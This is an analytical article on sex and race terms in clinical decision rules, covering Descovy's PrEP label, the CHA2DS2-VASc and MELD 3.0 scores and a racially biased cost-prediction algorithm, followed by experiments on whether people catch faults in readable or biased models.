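The current label, revised in June 2025, still excludes "individuals at risk from receptive vaginal sex". The main changes in that revision concerned HIV treatment for children. The stated reason for the exclusion is still that effectiveness in this population "has not been evaluated", though PURPOSE 1 had reported its results the year before. A doctor relying on the label would not learn that researchers had tested the pill in about 2,000 women, or that low adherence had left the result unclear.

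Some expert groups have updated their advice without waiting for the label to change. The AIDS Institute of New York State's health department now includes Descovy in its guideline as an alternative for vaginal exposure when a patient can't tolerate Truvada or doesn't want it (NYSDOH AI, 2025). A panel of the International Antiviral Society-USA also revised its prevention advice after the new data on women came out (IAS-USA, *Updated Recommendations From the 2024 International Antiviral Society-USA Panel*, 2025). Doctors may prescribe a drug outside its approved uses, so the exclusion does not stop a woman from getting Descovy, but it can make doctors and insurers reluctant.

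A person who read the label in 2019 and suspected bias would have been partly right. The label had the exclusion because the main trial had enrolled no one at risk through vaginal sex, not because the pill had been shown to fail in women. But it would not have been safe to assume that the pill worked in women either, because later trials have not yet settled how well Descovy protects them compared with Truvada.

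### What an algorithm would learn from these trials

If researchers had used the DISCOVER data to learn a rule for choosing between the two pills, they would have had no cisgender women to include in the reweighting described earlier. Overlap would fail completely for this group, and no statistical adjustment could fix that.

The form of the rule affects what a reader would see. The box method behind the learned HIV rule fits its boxes tightly around patients in the data. If the records gave sex at birth, everyone in DISCOVER would be male, so every line would include the condition "male" and women would get the default. A decision tree can't split patients on a characteristic they all share, so it would leave sex out, and a hospital that used it would choose pills for women based on evidence from men. A reader would probably object to the boxes and accept the tree, although both have the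 same gap in their data.

Adding the women from PURPOSE 1 would create a new problem. Among men and transgender women, 7 people taking Descovy were infected, compared with 15 taking Truvada. Among women, 39 taking Descovy were infected, compared with 16 taking Truvada, but half as many women took Truvada, so the 16 are equivalent to 32 in a group the size of Descovy's. A method that picks the drug with the lower infection rate would return "Descovy if male, Truvada if female". This rule would look like a biological discovery and would closely resemble FDA's exclusion.

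The evidence for such a rule is weak. The ratio of infection rates is 0.47 in the first trial and about 1.2 in the second, with a rough interval of 0.7 to 2.2 for the second. The intervals for both trials include 1, which would mean no difference between the pills. A rough test of whether the two ratios differ gives p = 0.08. Even a clear difference might not be due to sex, the only factor the printed rule would mention, because the trials took place in different countries, with different kinds of exposure and very different adherence.

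### The extra point for women in a stroke score

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets blood pool in the heart and form clots. If a clot travels to the brain, it causes a stroke. Blood thinners, or anticoagulants, prevent roughly two-thirds of these strokes but make serious bleeding more likely, so doctors prefer to give them to patients whose risk of stroke is high enough to justify it. For more than a decade they have estimated that risk with CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a points score whose name lists its contents:

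| Letter | Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|---|
| C | congestive heart failure | 1 |
| H | hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| A₂ | age 75 or over | 2 |
| D | diabetes | 1 |
| S₂ | earlier stroke or similar clot | 2 |
| V | vascular disease | 1 |
| A | age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Sc | sex category: female | 1 |

The score becomes a treatment rule only when a guideline adds a threshold, and in recent years the thresholds have been one point higher for women. This offsets the extra point, which by itself would seem to make it easier for women to get treatment. Guidelines have recommended a blood thinner for men with 2 points and women with 3. Men with 1 point and women with 2 are borderline, and the doctor should consider treatment.

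Someone who saw only those thresholds might complain that women have to be sicker than men to qualify. In fact the two differences cancel out. Write v for the points from everything except sex, and let f be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The rule recommends treatment if

v + f ≥ 2 + f,

which is the same as v ≥ 2. The female point has no effect on the decision, like the word "gender" in one of the diabetes rules, and the reader needs both the score and the thresholds to find that out.

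The point did affect treatment under the 2014 American guideline, which recommended a blood thinner at 2 points for everyone. A 2019 update introduced the separate thresholds. A clinic that still applies the single threshold, or a doctor who forgets the adjustment, will treat women at fewer points from other risk factors than men.

### Europe's version without sex

In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology removed the point for women from the score. The new version, CHA₂DS₂-VA, appears in *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation* (Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues, 2024). Medical Independent's *New ESC AF guidelines launched during congress* (2024) lists the change among the guideline's key new features. *The 2024 European Society of Cardiology Atrial Fibrillation Guidelines* (Dan and Martinez-Rubio) sets out the lower thresholds. Patients with 0 points do not get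 a blood thinner, doctors should consider one for patients with 1 point (a class 2a recommendation), and the recommendation becomes firm at 2 points.

A 68-year-old woman who has atrial fibrillation and none of the other conditions gets 1 point for her age and 1 for her sex. The table compares her with a man of the same age, and then with patients who also have high blood pressure.

| Patient, aged 68 | Old score | Single threshold of 2 | Separate thresholds | New score | 2024 European rule |
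|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, no other condition | 2 | recommend | consider | 1 | consider |
| Man, no other condition | 1 | below threshold | consider | 1 | consider |
| Woman with high blood pressure | 3 | recommend | recommend | 2 | recommend |
| Man with high blood pressure | 2 | recommend | recommend | 2 | recommend |

The new score changes none of these decisions for a doctor who was already using the separate thresholds correctly. It matters in the first row, where under a single threshold the woman would have received a firm recommendation but the man would not.

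Supporters of the change point to women like her. The Hospitalist quotes the cardiologist Usha Tedrow, who calls the decision "very thoughtful" and denies that it was "intended to discount risk in women". Tedrow is concerned about recommending blood thinners to women "for whom it is not appropriate". A score without sex is also simpler to use, and doctors don't have to decide how to score transgender patients or people who take sex hormones.

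The older research also gives reason to doubt a fixed point for female sex. Studies from more than a decade ago found more strokes among women with atrial fibrillation than among men with the condition, but the difference was larger at older ages and in women with other risk factors. Sex acted as a risk modifier, changing the effect of other characteristics. A points score can't represent this because it adds the same point for a healthy woman of 50 as for a woman of 80 with diabetes.

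However, the studies did find a higher risk in many women, and doctors often failed to give women the blood thinners they needed. The extra point reminded doctors of that risk. Without it, some may wrongly conclude that a woman of 80 and a man of 80 with the same conditions have the same risk. Dan and Martinez-Rubio report that leaving sex out has caused debate.

MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, describes the new score as predicting about as well as the old one, pending further validation. But similar overall accuracy can hide an error in one sex. Suppose that among patients with 2 points on the new score, 2.0% of men and 2.6% of women would have a stroke each year without treatment. With equal numbers of men and women, the score's average risk of 2.3% is too high for the men and too low for the women. Comparing predicted with actual strokes separately for each sex would reveal these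 errors.

The 2023 American guideline kept the old score but gave it a smaller role. José Joglar, who led the guideline committee, told The Hospitalist that the guideline had already included the European idea in a different form. His committee wanted doctors to start from a patient's estimated yearly risk of stroke, with female sex as a modifier. The guideline firmly recommends blood thinners from a risk of about 2% a year, which the committee equates with 2 points for men and 3 for women. The two guidelines therefore lead to much the same treatment, although only the American one mentions sex.

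Leaving sex out of the rule also doesn't give men and women equal treatment rates. Women with atrial fibrillation tend to be older than men with it, so more of them reach the threshold through the points for age. The European rule therefore still fails the standard of action fairness, and scores that omit sex can have more serious faults.

### How to judge a sex term

Both disputes depended on facts outside the wording of the rule. A reader who finds sex in a treatment rule should first look for a biological reason. Descovy's label has a restriction with a well-supported one. It bars people who have HIV, or don't know whether they have it, from taking the pill for prevention, because its two drugs are not a complete treatment and a virus already in the body can become resistant to them. Such resistance appeared in DISCOVER, where four people in the Truvada group who had probably caught HIV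 before the trial became resistant to emtricitabine. The exclusion of vaginal sex has weaker support, since the theory about tissue is disputed and the label cites only an absence of evidence.

The reader should then ask whether the effect of treatment differs by sex. A difference in risk alone may or may not matter. It did not in the insulin example given earlier, where the drug added the same benefit in both groups. Blood thinners work another way, because they prevent a share of the strokes that would otherwise occur. The net gain for a group g is roughly

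Δ(g) = r × s(g) − h,

where s(g) is the group's risk of stroke without treatment, r the share of strokes that the drug prevents and h the harm from bleeding, on the same scale. If r is two-thirds, a risk of 1.2% in men means 0.8 strokes prevented per 100 patients a year, and a risk of 1.8% in women means 1.2. With h at 1.0, treatment helps the women and harms the men, even though the drug prevents the same share of strokes in both. A sex term could then be justified, provided that the difference in risk is real and that age and other conditions do not already account for it.

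How much anyone can know about a drug's effects in each sex depends on whether researchers studied both. Women made up more than a third of the patients in the large trials of newer blood thinners, so there is direct evidence that these drugs work for them. In 2019 there was no such evidence for Descovy in women. FDA printed its reason beside the exclusion, so readers could see that it reflected missing data. A learned rule contains only the condition, so the reader has to ask how many women received each treatment.

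Finally, the reviewer has to work out who would lose if the term were removed. Without the exclusion, Descovy would become an approved choice for women whose kidneys work poorly. HIV teaching material from the University of Washington advises against Truvada for prevention when creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 60 ml a minute, whereas Descovy's label allows it down to 30. A woman with a clearance of 45 therefore has no approved daily pill for vaginal exposure, while a man with the same result can take Descovy for anal sex. In 2019 she had no approved drug of any kind. *Pre-exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP) to Prevent HIV During Periconception, Antepartum, and Postpartum Periods* notes that FDA has since approved two injections that protect against vaginal exposure, cabotegravir in 2021 and lenacapavir in 2025.

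Removing the exclusion could also hurt some women. If Descovy protects less well than Truvada against HIV from vaginal exposure, women who switched would run a higher risk of infection without knowing it. They might not gain much in return. POZ reports that Descovy's advantages for kidneys and bones show up in laboratory markers but may not mean fewer fractures, and that it has a worse effect on blood fats than Truvada.

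Deleting the point for female sex from the stroke score affects women with one other risk factor, in clinics that used a single threshold for both sexes. Some of these women will no longer get a blood thinner. A few may have a stroke that the drug would have prevented, and others will avoid a serious bleed. Which group is larger depends on these women's stroke and bleeding rates, which a clinic would have to look up or measure before calling the deleted point a bias or a safeguard.

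## Two deployed scores, one without sex and one without race

In July 2023, the American transplant system added sex to the score that ranks patients for donated livers, a year before European cardiologists removed it from their stroke score. The earlier liver formula used only blood tests, yet women were less likely than men to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. Another American score, which hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, left out race but ranked Black patients below white patients who were no sicker. In both cases, researchers found the disparity by comparing results between groups.

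### The MELD formula

MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months without a transplant. The United States has used it since 2002 to decide who gets the next suitable liver, and patients with higher scores have priority. The original formula is

M = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 ln(INR) + 6.43.

Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, and the INR measures how slowly blood clots. The score includes creatinine, the kidney marker from the intensive care data, because the kidneys often fail along with the liver. Values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4 mg/dL counts as 4. The final score is a whole number from 6 to 40.

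In 2016 the transplant system added sodium (Na), since a low level is a sign of danger. For patients with M above 11, the score became

MELD-Na = M + 1.32 × (137 − Na) − 0.033 × M × (137 − Na).

At a sodium level of 137 or more, this adds nothing. A reader checking the two-line rule for bias would find four laboratory values and some constants. None of these values is an obvious proxy for sex, unlike weight in the HIV rule.

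### Why creatinine understates kidney disease in women

Muscles produce creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so the level in the blood is roughly

creatinine level = production / removal.

Women have less muscle than men on average and therefore produce less creatinine. If a woman produces 20% less than a man and her kidneys work as badly as his, her creatinine level will be 20% lower. The formula treats the lower level as a sign of healthier kidneys and gives her fewer points.

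A kidney specialist might have caught this by reading the formula, because common equations for estimating kidney function from creatinine adjust for sex. But nobody could have worked out from the formula how many women would miss a transplant as a result, because that also depends on the other blood tests, the supply of livers and the rules for sharing them.

Medical Xpress (2022) cites a study in which women on the waiting list were 14.4% less likely than men to get a liver and 8.6% more likely to die waiting. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap began with MELD. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* describes the disparities as absent before MELD was introduced, but *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites a transplant rate for women 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards.

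Julie Heimbach, a transplant surgeon quoted in Healio (2022), calls the creatinine points "the primary factor" but names two others. Patients with liver cancer, who are more often men, received extra priority that was set too high at the time. Height also played a part, because a small patient can't safely receive a large liver.

In 2012, changes to the sharing rules gave additional priority to patients with scores above 35 and above 15. *Sex Differences in Excess Mortality* finds that the pattern of sex disparities changed after that year, and suggests that the new rules sent livers to men whose scores were higher only because of their sex. If so, the new rules made the score more harmful to women even though its formula stayed the same.

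### How MELD 3.0 responded

The version adopted in 2023, MELD 3.0, has a term for sex. It also adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and caps creatinine at 3 mg/dL instead of 4:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − Na) − 0.24 (137 − Na) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6.

Take a man and a woman, both aged 55, with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a sodium level of 137. His creatinine is 2.0 and hers is 1.6. A standard equation gives them nearly the same kidney function, about 39 ml a minute for him and 38 for her. Under the old formula, he scores

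9.57 × 0.693 + 3.78 × 1.099 + 11.20 × 0.405 + 6.43 = 21.76,

and she scores 19.62, because ln(1.6) is only 0.470. The new scores depend on albumin, so the table shows them for a normal level of 3.5 g/dL and a low level of 2.5.

| | Old formula | MELD 3.0, albumin 3.5 | MELD 3.0, albumin 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, creatinine 2.0 | 21.76 | 22.42 | 23.00 |
| Woman, creatinine 1.6 | 19.62 | 21.26 | 22.25 |
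| Gap | 2.14 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Gap without the 1.33 points | 2.14 | 2.49 | 2.08 |

After rounding, she scores two points below him under the old formula and one point below him under MELD 3.0. When albumin is normal, all of the improvement comes from the sex term. Without it, the gap would have grown, because MELD 3.0 gives creatinine more weight.

A fixed bonus suits some patients better than others. If the man's creatinine were 4.0 and the woman's 3.2, both would count as 3.0 under the new cap, and the bonus would put her 1.33 points ahead. The same happens at 1.0 and 0.8, since both count as 1. Whether that is unfair to men depends on how many women with such results die, because the developers of MELD 3.0 fitted the score to deaths on the waiting list, not to kidney function alone. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* calls for further study of the 1.33 points to avoid over-correction.

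The new formula was only slightly more accurate overall, so a comparison on accuracy alone would have given little reason to switch. The AUC for death within 90 days rose from 0.862 to 0.869. In the developers' simulation, deaths on the waiting list fell by less than 1%, from 7,850 to 7,788. Yet the new formula moved 14.9% of women into a higher score category, according to Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*.

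The transplant system also had to decide whom the term applies to. *Reply* (Duong, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a new field in the patient's record called "Sex for the Purposes of Adult MELD Calculation". Staff fill it in with the patient. A transgender woman who takes feminising hormones, for example, can be recorded as female.

### Results since 2023

*MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) compares the year before the change with the year after, for patients aged 12 and over who were waiting only for a liver. The first two rows below are rates per 100 years of waiting. The last row is the share of patients who died or became too sick for a transplant, calculated from the report's counts.

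| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants per 100 person-years | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths or removals as too sick per 100 person-years | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Share of patients who died or became too sick | 8.8% | 7.7% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

The gap in transplants closed. Some of the women's gain had nothing to do with the formula, because men's rate rose too. OPTN/SRTR, the national transplant network and its registry, link the general rise to new ways of recovering and preserving organs. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, study the change with a difference-in-differences design, a method that compares how much each group's results changed. Applied to the table, it gives

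(112.0 − 78.7) − (108.9 − 92.4) = 16.8

additional transplants per 100 person-years for women. This is the effect of MELD 3.0 only if nothing else that year helped one sex more than the other.

Men may have lost some transplants at first. In an early analysis, SRTR (2024) found that the transplant rate rose from 93 to 106 per 100 person-years for women and fell from 104 to 101 for men.

The evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. Women's rate of death or removal per year of waiting was 16% higher than men's before the change and 20% higher after it, though the increase could easily be due to chance. But the gap between the sexes in the share of patients who died or were removed shrank from 1.4 percentage points to 0.8. Both results can be true because women now spend less time on the list, so fewer die waiting even though a year of waiting is as dangerous as before.

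This may help explain why experts describe the results differently. Allison Kwong, who helped develop MELD 3.0, says in AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* that waiting-list mortality and transplant rates "between men and women are the same". The Hospitalist quotes a more careful statement that women's rates "more closely approximate" men's.

Di Napoli and colleagues conclude instead that MELD 3.0 failed to close the survival gap, but their own figures show that it fell by almost half, from 0.95 to 0.51 percentage points. Before the change, 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days on the list. Afterwards 92.3% and 92.8% did, so survival got slightly worse for both sexes. The paper's headline figure, a 16% higher risk of death for women, combines the two periods, so it can't show whether the gap changed. The researchers also describe both periods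 as 443 days long, but the dates they give are about 324 and 417 days apart.

Small patients are still at a disadvantage. In Plasencia's data, patients with the smallest body surface area received transplants at 61% of the rate of the largest patients, both before and after the change. MELD 3.0 adds 1.33 points for every woman, whatever her height, and no extra points for short men. Its developers considered height but found that sex had a larger and more consistent effect. An audit by sex alone would now show equal transplant rates and miss the lower rate among small patients of either sex.

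### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The second score came from a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined this algorithm, one of the most widely used.

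Each year the algorithm used a patient's insurance claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict how much their care would cost over the next year. Its developer had deliberately excluded race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile.

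Obermeyer and colleagues had unusually good access, with the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, as well as the patients' medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. A score R treats two groups alike with respect to an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. Statisticians call this calibration.

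The researchers checked the condition for two outcomes, cost and health. It nearly held for cost, since at the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But it failed badly for health. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed that the Black patients were sicker. An auditor who tested the algorithm only on cost, the outcome it was built to predict, would have passed it.

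The two results differ because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less a year on average. All the patients had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to get to appointments or take time off work. The researchers also point to discrimination and distrust of doctors. A patient who gets less care costs less, so an accurate prediction of cost will understate how ill that patient is.

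### Changing the prediction target

In the study's best-known result, fixing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The abstract's wording could be misread as giving the percentage of all Black patients who would get help. The figures come from a simulation in which the researchers replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. No real algorithm could do this, because the swaps used information about patients' health that became available only later.

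A more realistic test was to train three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, but each with a different target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays that better care might avoid, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

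| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The new model was better at finding sick patients, which was the programme's purpose, and somewhat worse at finding expensive ones.

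Even this target is imperfect. A chronic condition counts only if a doctor records it, so people who see doctors less often may still look healthier than they are. Ideally, a programme should choose the patients it would help most, but higher risk does not always mean greater benefit, as the insulin example showed. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

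Doctors who saw the scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health, it would have been 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include improvements in a later version of the product. NIHCM, a foundation that funded the study, reports that the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health algorithms. Eight leading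 insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's article on the study, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

### Would a readable version have revealed the fault?

Imagine that the manufacturer had replaced its algorithm with a formula anyone could follow:

score = half of last year's spending + $1,500 for each chronic condition.

Suppose patients with a score above $12,500 enter the programme. A white patient with four conditions and $14,000 of spending scores $13,000 and gets in. A Black patient with the same four conditions and $12,200 of spending scores $12,100 and does not. The formula doesn't mention race, and both of its terms are sensible predictors of cost.

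Removing the spending term, which a suspicious reader might object to, and retraining the model would not solve the problem, because the remaining terms would still predict cost. Black patients in the study had lower costs for surgery and specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts spending adds points for whatever usually leads to expensive care, even if some of the sickest patients never receive that care.

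Adding race would not help much either. At the same score, Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than white patients, at the median and in the top 5% of scores, so a race term would raise their scores only slightly. In MELD, by contrast, a sex term could help because the target, death on the waiting list, was right and the problem was a blood test whose results mean different things in women and men. An auditor who always treated sensitive variables as faults, or always as remedies, would misjudge one of these two cases.

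A reader could have found the fault by asking what the score predicts. The answer is "expected cost next year", and it takes no mathematics to see that cost is not the same as need. But the formula might be printed without that label. The same list of terms could be headed "health risk", which is how hospitals used the score.

In practice, knowing that the algorithm predicted cost was not enough to expose its bias. Cost prediction was standard across the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Both facts were available, and Obermeyer and colleagues connected them using data, which also let them measure the disparity and how much a new target would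 reduce it.

### What 690 clinical instruments contain

Few medical scores name race. Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, reviewed the 690 scores, checklists and calculators on the MDCalc website as of March 2023. Half use five or fewer variables, so most are easy to read. Only 13 (1.9%) include race or ethnicity. A search for race would therefore find nothing in the other 677, but that is little evidence that they work equally well for everyone.

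A formula may also include race for a good reason. Obra and colleagues note that race adjustments sometimes correct for data that are less accurate for one group. Other variables may introduce bias without naming any group. Family history, which appears in 1.4% of the instruments, can make recent immigrants look healthier if nobody has documented their relatives' illnesses. The recorded severity of abdominal pain may depend on whether the patient or the clinician rates it.

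The review found more widespread reasons for concern in the studies behind the instruments. About 73% of the participants were white and 55% were male. Among the 374 instruments with usable data on sex, 242 (65%) came from studies with more men than women. For 25 instruments, all the participants were of one sex, which makes sense for an ovarian cancer instrument but not for the HAM-D, a widely used depression scale.

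The definition of the outcome can also introduce bias, as it did in the care-management algorithm. For 177 instruments (26%), researchers had to follow patients to learn their outcomes, and for 70 of these they relied at least partly on phone calls or visits. The study that produced the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a scan after a head injury, excluded patients whom the researchers could not reach. People without a phone, transport or a stable address are more likely to be missing from such a study. If their injuries or recoveries differ from other people's, the rule will fit them less well, and readers won't be able to tell this from its wording.

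Obra and colleagues studied publications, not patient data, so these figures describe possible sources of bias. They call an instrument biased only if it has performed worse for some group. They recommend publishing each instrument with a "model card" that summarizes who took part in the original study, how the instrument performed on other patients, and any known differences between groups. A clinician using a five-item score could then see whether it had been tested on patients like theirs.

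## Experiments on whether people notice faults in models they can read

A readable rule protects patients only if somebody notices its faults. Nobody asked the ten practitioners who rated the HIV rule to look for faults, and the expert who translated the diabetes rules introduced new ones. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers can plant a fault in a model and measure how people respond. Most of these experiments tested lay people on tasks outside medicine, so their results apply only loosely to clinicians.

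### Apartment prices and a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers recruited 3,800 Americans online and asked them to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a simple formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the prices it predicted. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

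The model overvalued bathrooms, adding $350,000 to an apartment's price for each one. Near the end, participants saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay that much more. In three of the four experiments, participants who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

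| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Who corrected the price more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | people who could not see the formula (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | people who could not see the formula (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 999 | people made their own estimate before seeing the model | no clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | shorter test | people who could not see the formula (p < 0.001) |
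| 4, with warning | 403 | a message pointed out the unusual number of bathrooms | no clear difference (p = 0.996) |

The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the odd apartment. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation. People who had already made their own estimate had looked at the apartment before any formula could distract them, and the warning drew everyone's attention to the bathrooms. (For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning left a difference with p = 0.10, so a small gap may remain.)

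Despite these results, reading a model may still help people find its faults. The participants priced one apartment after another with the formula on the screen, much as a doctor might use a rule at the bedside, but someone reviewing a rule for bias reads it as a whole and looks for weak points. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they designed the test. They saw from their formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they remark that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

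Participants who saw the two-feature formula were also the best at predicting the model's output, so understanding a rule and catching its mistakes are separate skills. The researchers note that they did not test rule lists, expert users or medicine, among other cases.

### Clinicians and a biased X-ray model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations of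 the predictions.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the planted biases, which made a model rate pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The model's explanations were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray it relied on. They highlighted bones, whose density reveals a person's age, although pneumonia affects the lungs. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice something was wrong.

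The table shows the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, calculated from the changes that the study reports.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points. The confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have had no effect or may have recovered almost two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Most of the loss came from clinicians accepting diagnoses that the patients did not have.

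A heat map is much harder to interpret than a readable rule, though. To find the fault, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones and work out that the model was using them to estimate age. In a rule such as "if aged 80 or over, diagnose pneumonia", the clinician would see the use of age directly. More clinicians would presumably have objected to such a rule, but the study did not test one. The data are also from 2022 and early 2023, and clinicians may have become more familiar with AI mistakes since then.

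*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another experiment showing how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence experts. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists supposed AI ratings of mammograms, some of them wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain could be due to chance.

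### Bias by name and bias by proxy

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to the problem of the HIV rule. The researchers asked 350 Americans whether borrowers would repay their loans on time, and showed them predictions from a model deliberately biased against women. One version of the model used the borrower's gender, and the other used the borrower's university, so that women's colleges served as a proxy for gender.

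Each participant first judged ten applicants. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, so the women's predicted rate was 67% of the men's (0.4 / 0.6). Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each characteristic had raised or lowered the prediction. The researchers calculated the bars from the model's weights, so the charts accurately reflected the model.

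| Effect of showing the chart | Model that used gender | Model that used university |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people recognised the model as unfair | more did | no clear change |
| Share of women whom people expected to repay | fell | fell |
| Equality between women and men in people's decisions | worsened | worsened |

People therefore noticed the bias when the chart included "gender" but missed it when the chart included a college. More surprisingly, the second row shows that even people who recognised the unfairness followed the model more closely when they saw its reasons. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people justify the predictions to themselves. Following the model also made people more accurate when measured against the data, because the researchers had assigned late repayments to women more often to imitate historical bias.

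The researchers then told participants that the model had treated women worse. Some also learned which colleges were associated with women. These disclosures made participants who saw the charts of the university model more likely to recognise the unfairness and led them to accept more women. Among participants without charts, learning both facts raised awareness but did not clearly change decisions. Participants had not known who attends which college, and they could not have learned it from any explanation of the model's arithmetic. A reader of the HIV rule similarly needs to know how much the women and men in the trial weigh.

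Clinicians know that women weigh less than men on average, so they might recognise weight as a proxy more readily than these participants recognised colleges. A hospital committee that meets to find bias should also do better than people who hadn't been told to look for it. But it might raise false alarms. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Schoeffer and colleagues in which explanations that highlighted a protected attribute made people see the AI as less fair. People who saw it as less fair overrode it more often, even where this made the decisions less fair.

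### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also tried showing users a measure of a model's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 lay people decide whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers generated the charts at random because they had no access to a real model. They report that people treated the sexes and races more equally when they saw the charts than when they decided alone.

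The design offers a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and luck produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. If someone tosses a coin for n men and n women, the average gap between the shares of men and women denied parole is

C(2n, n) / 4ⁿ,

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n people out of 2n. For four men and four women, this is 70 / 256, or 27 percentage points, although a coin has no bias against anyone.

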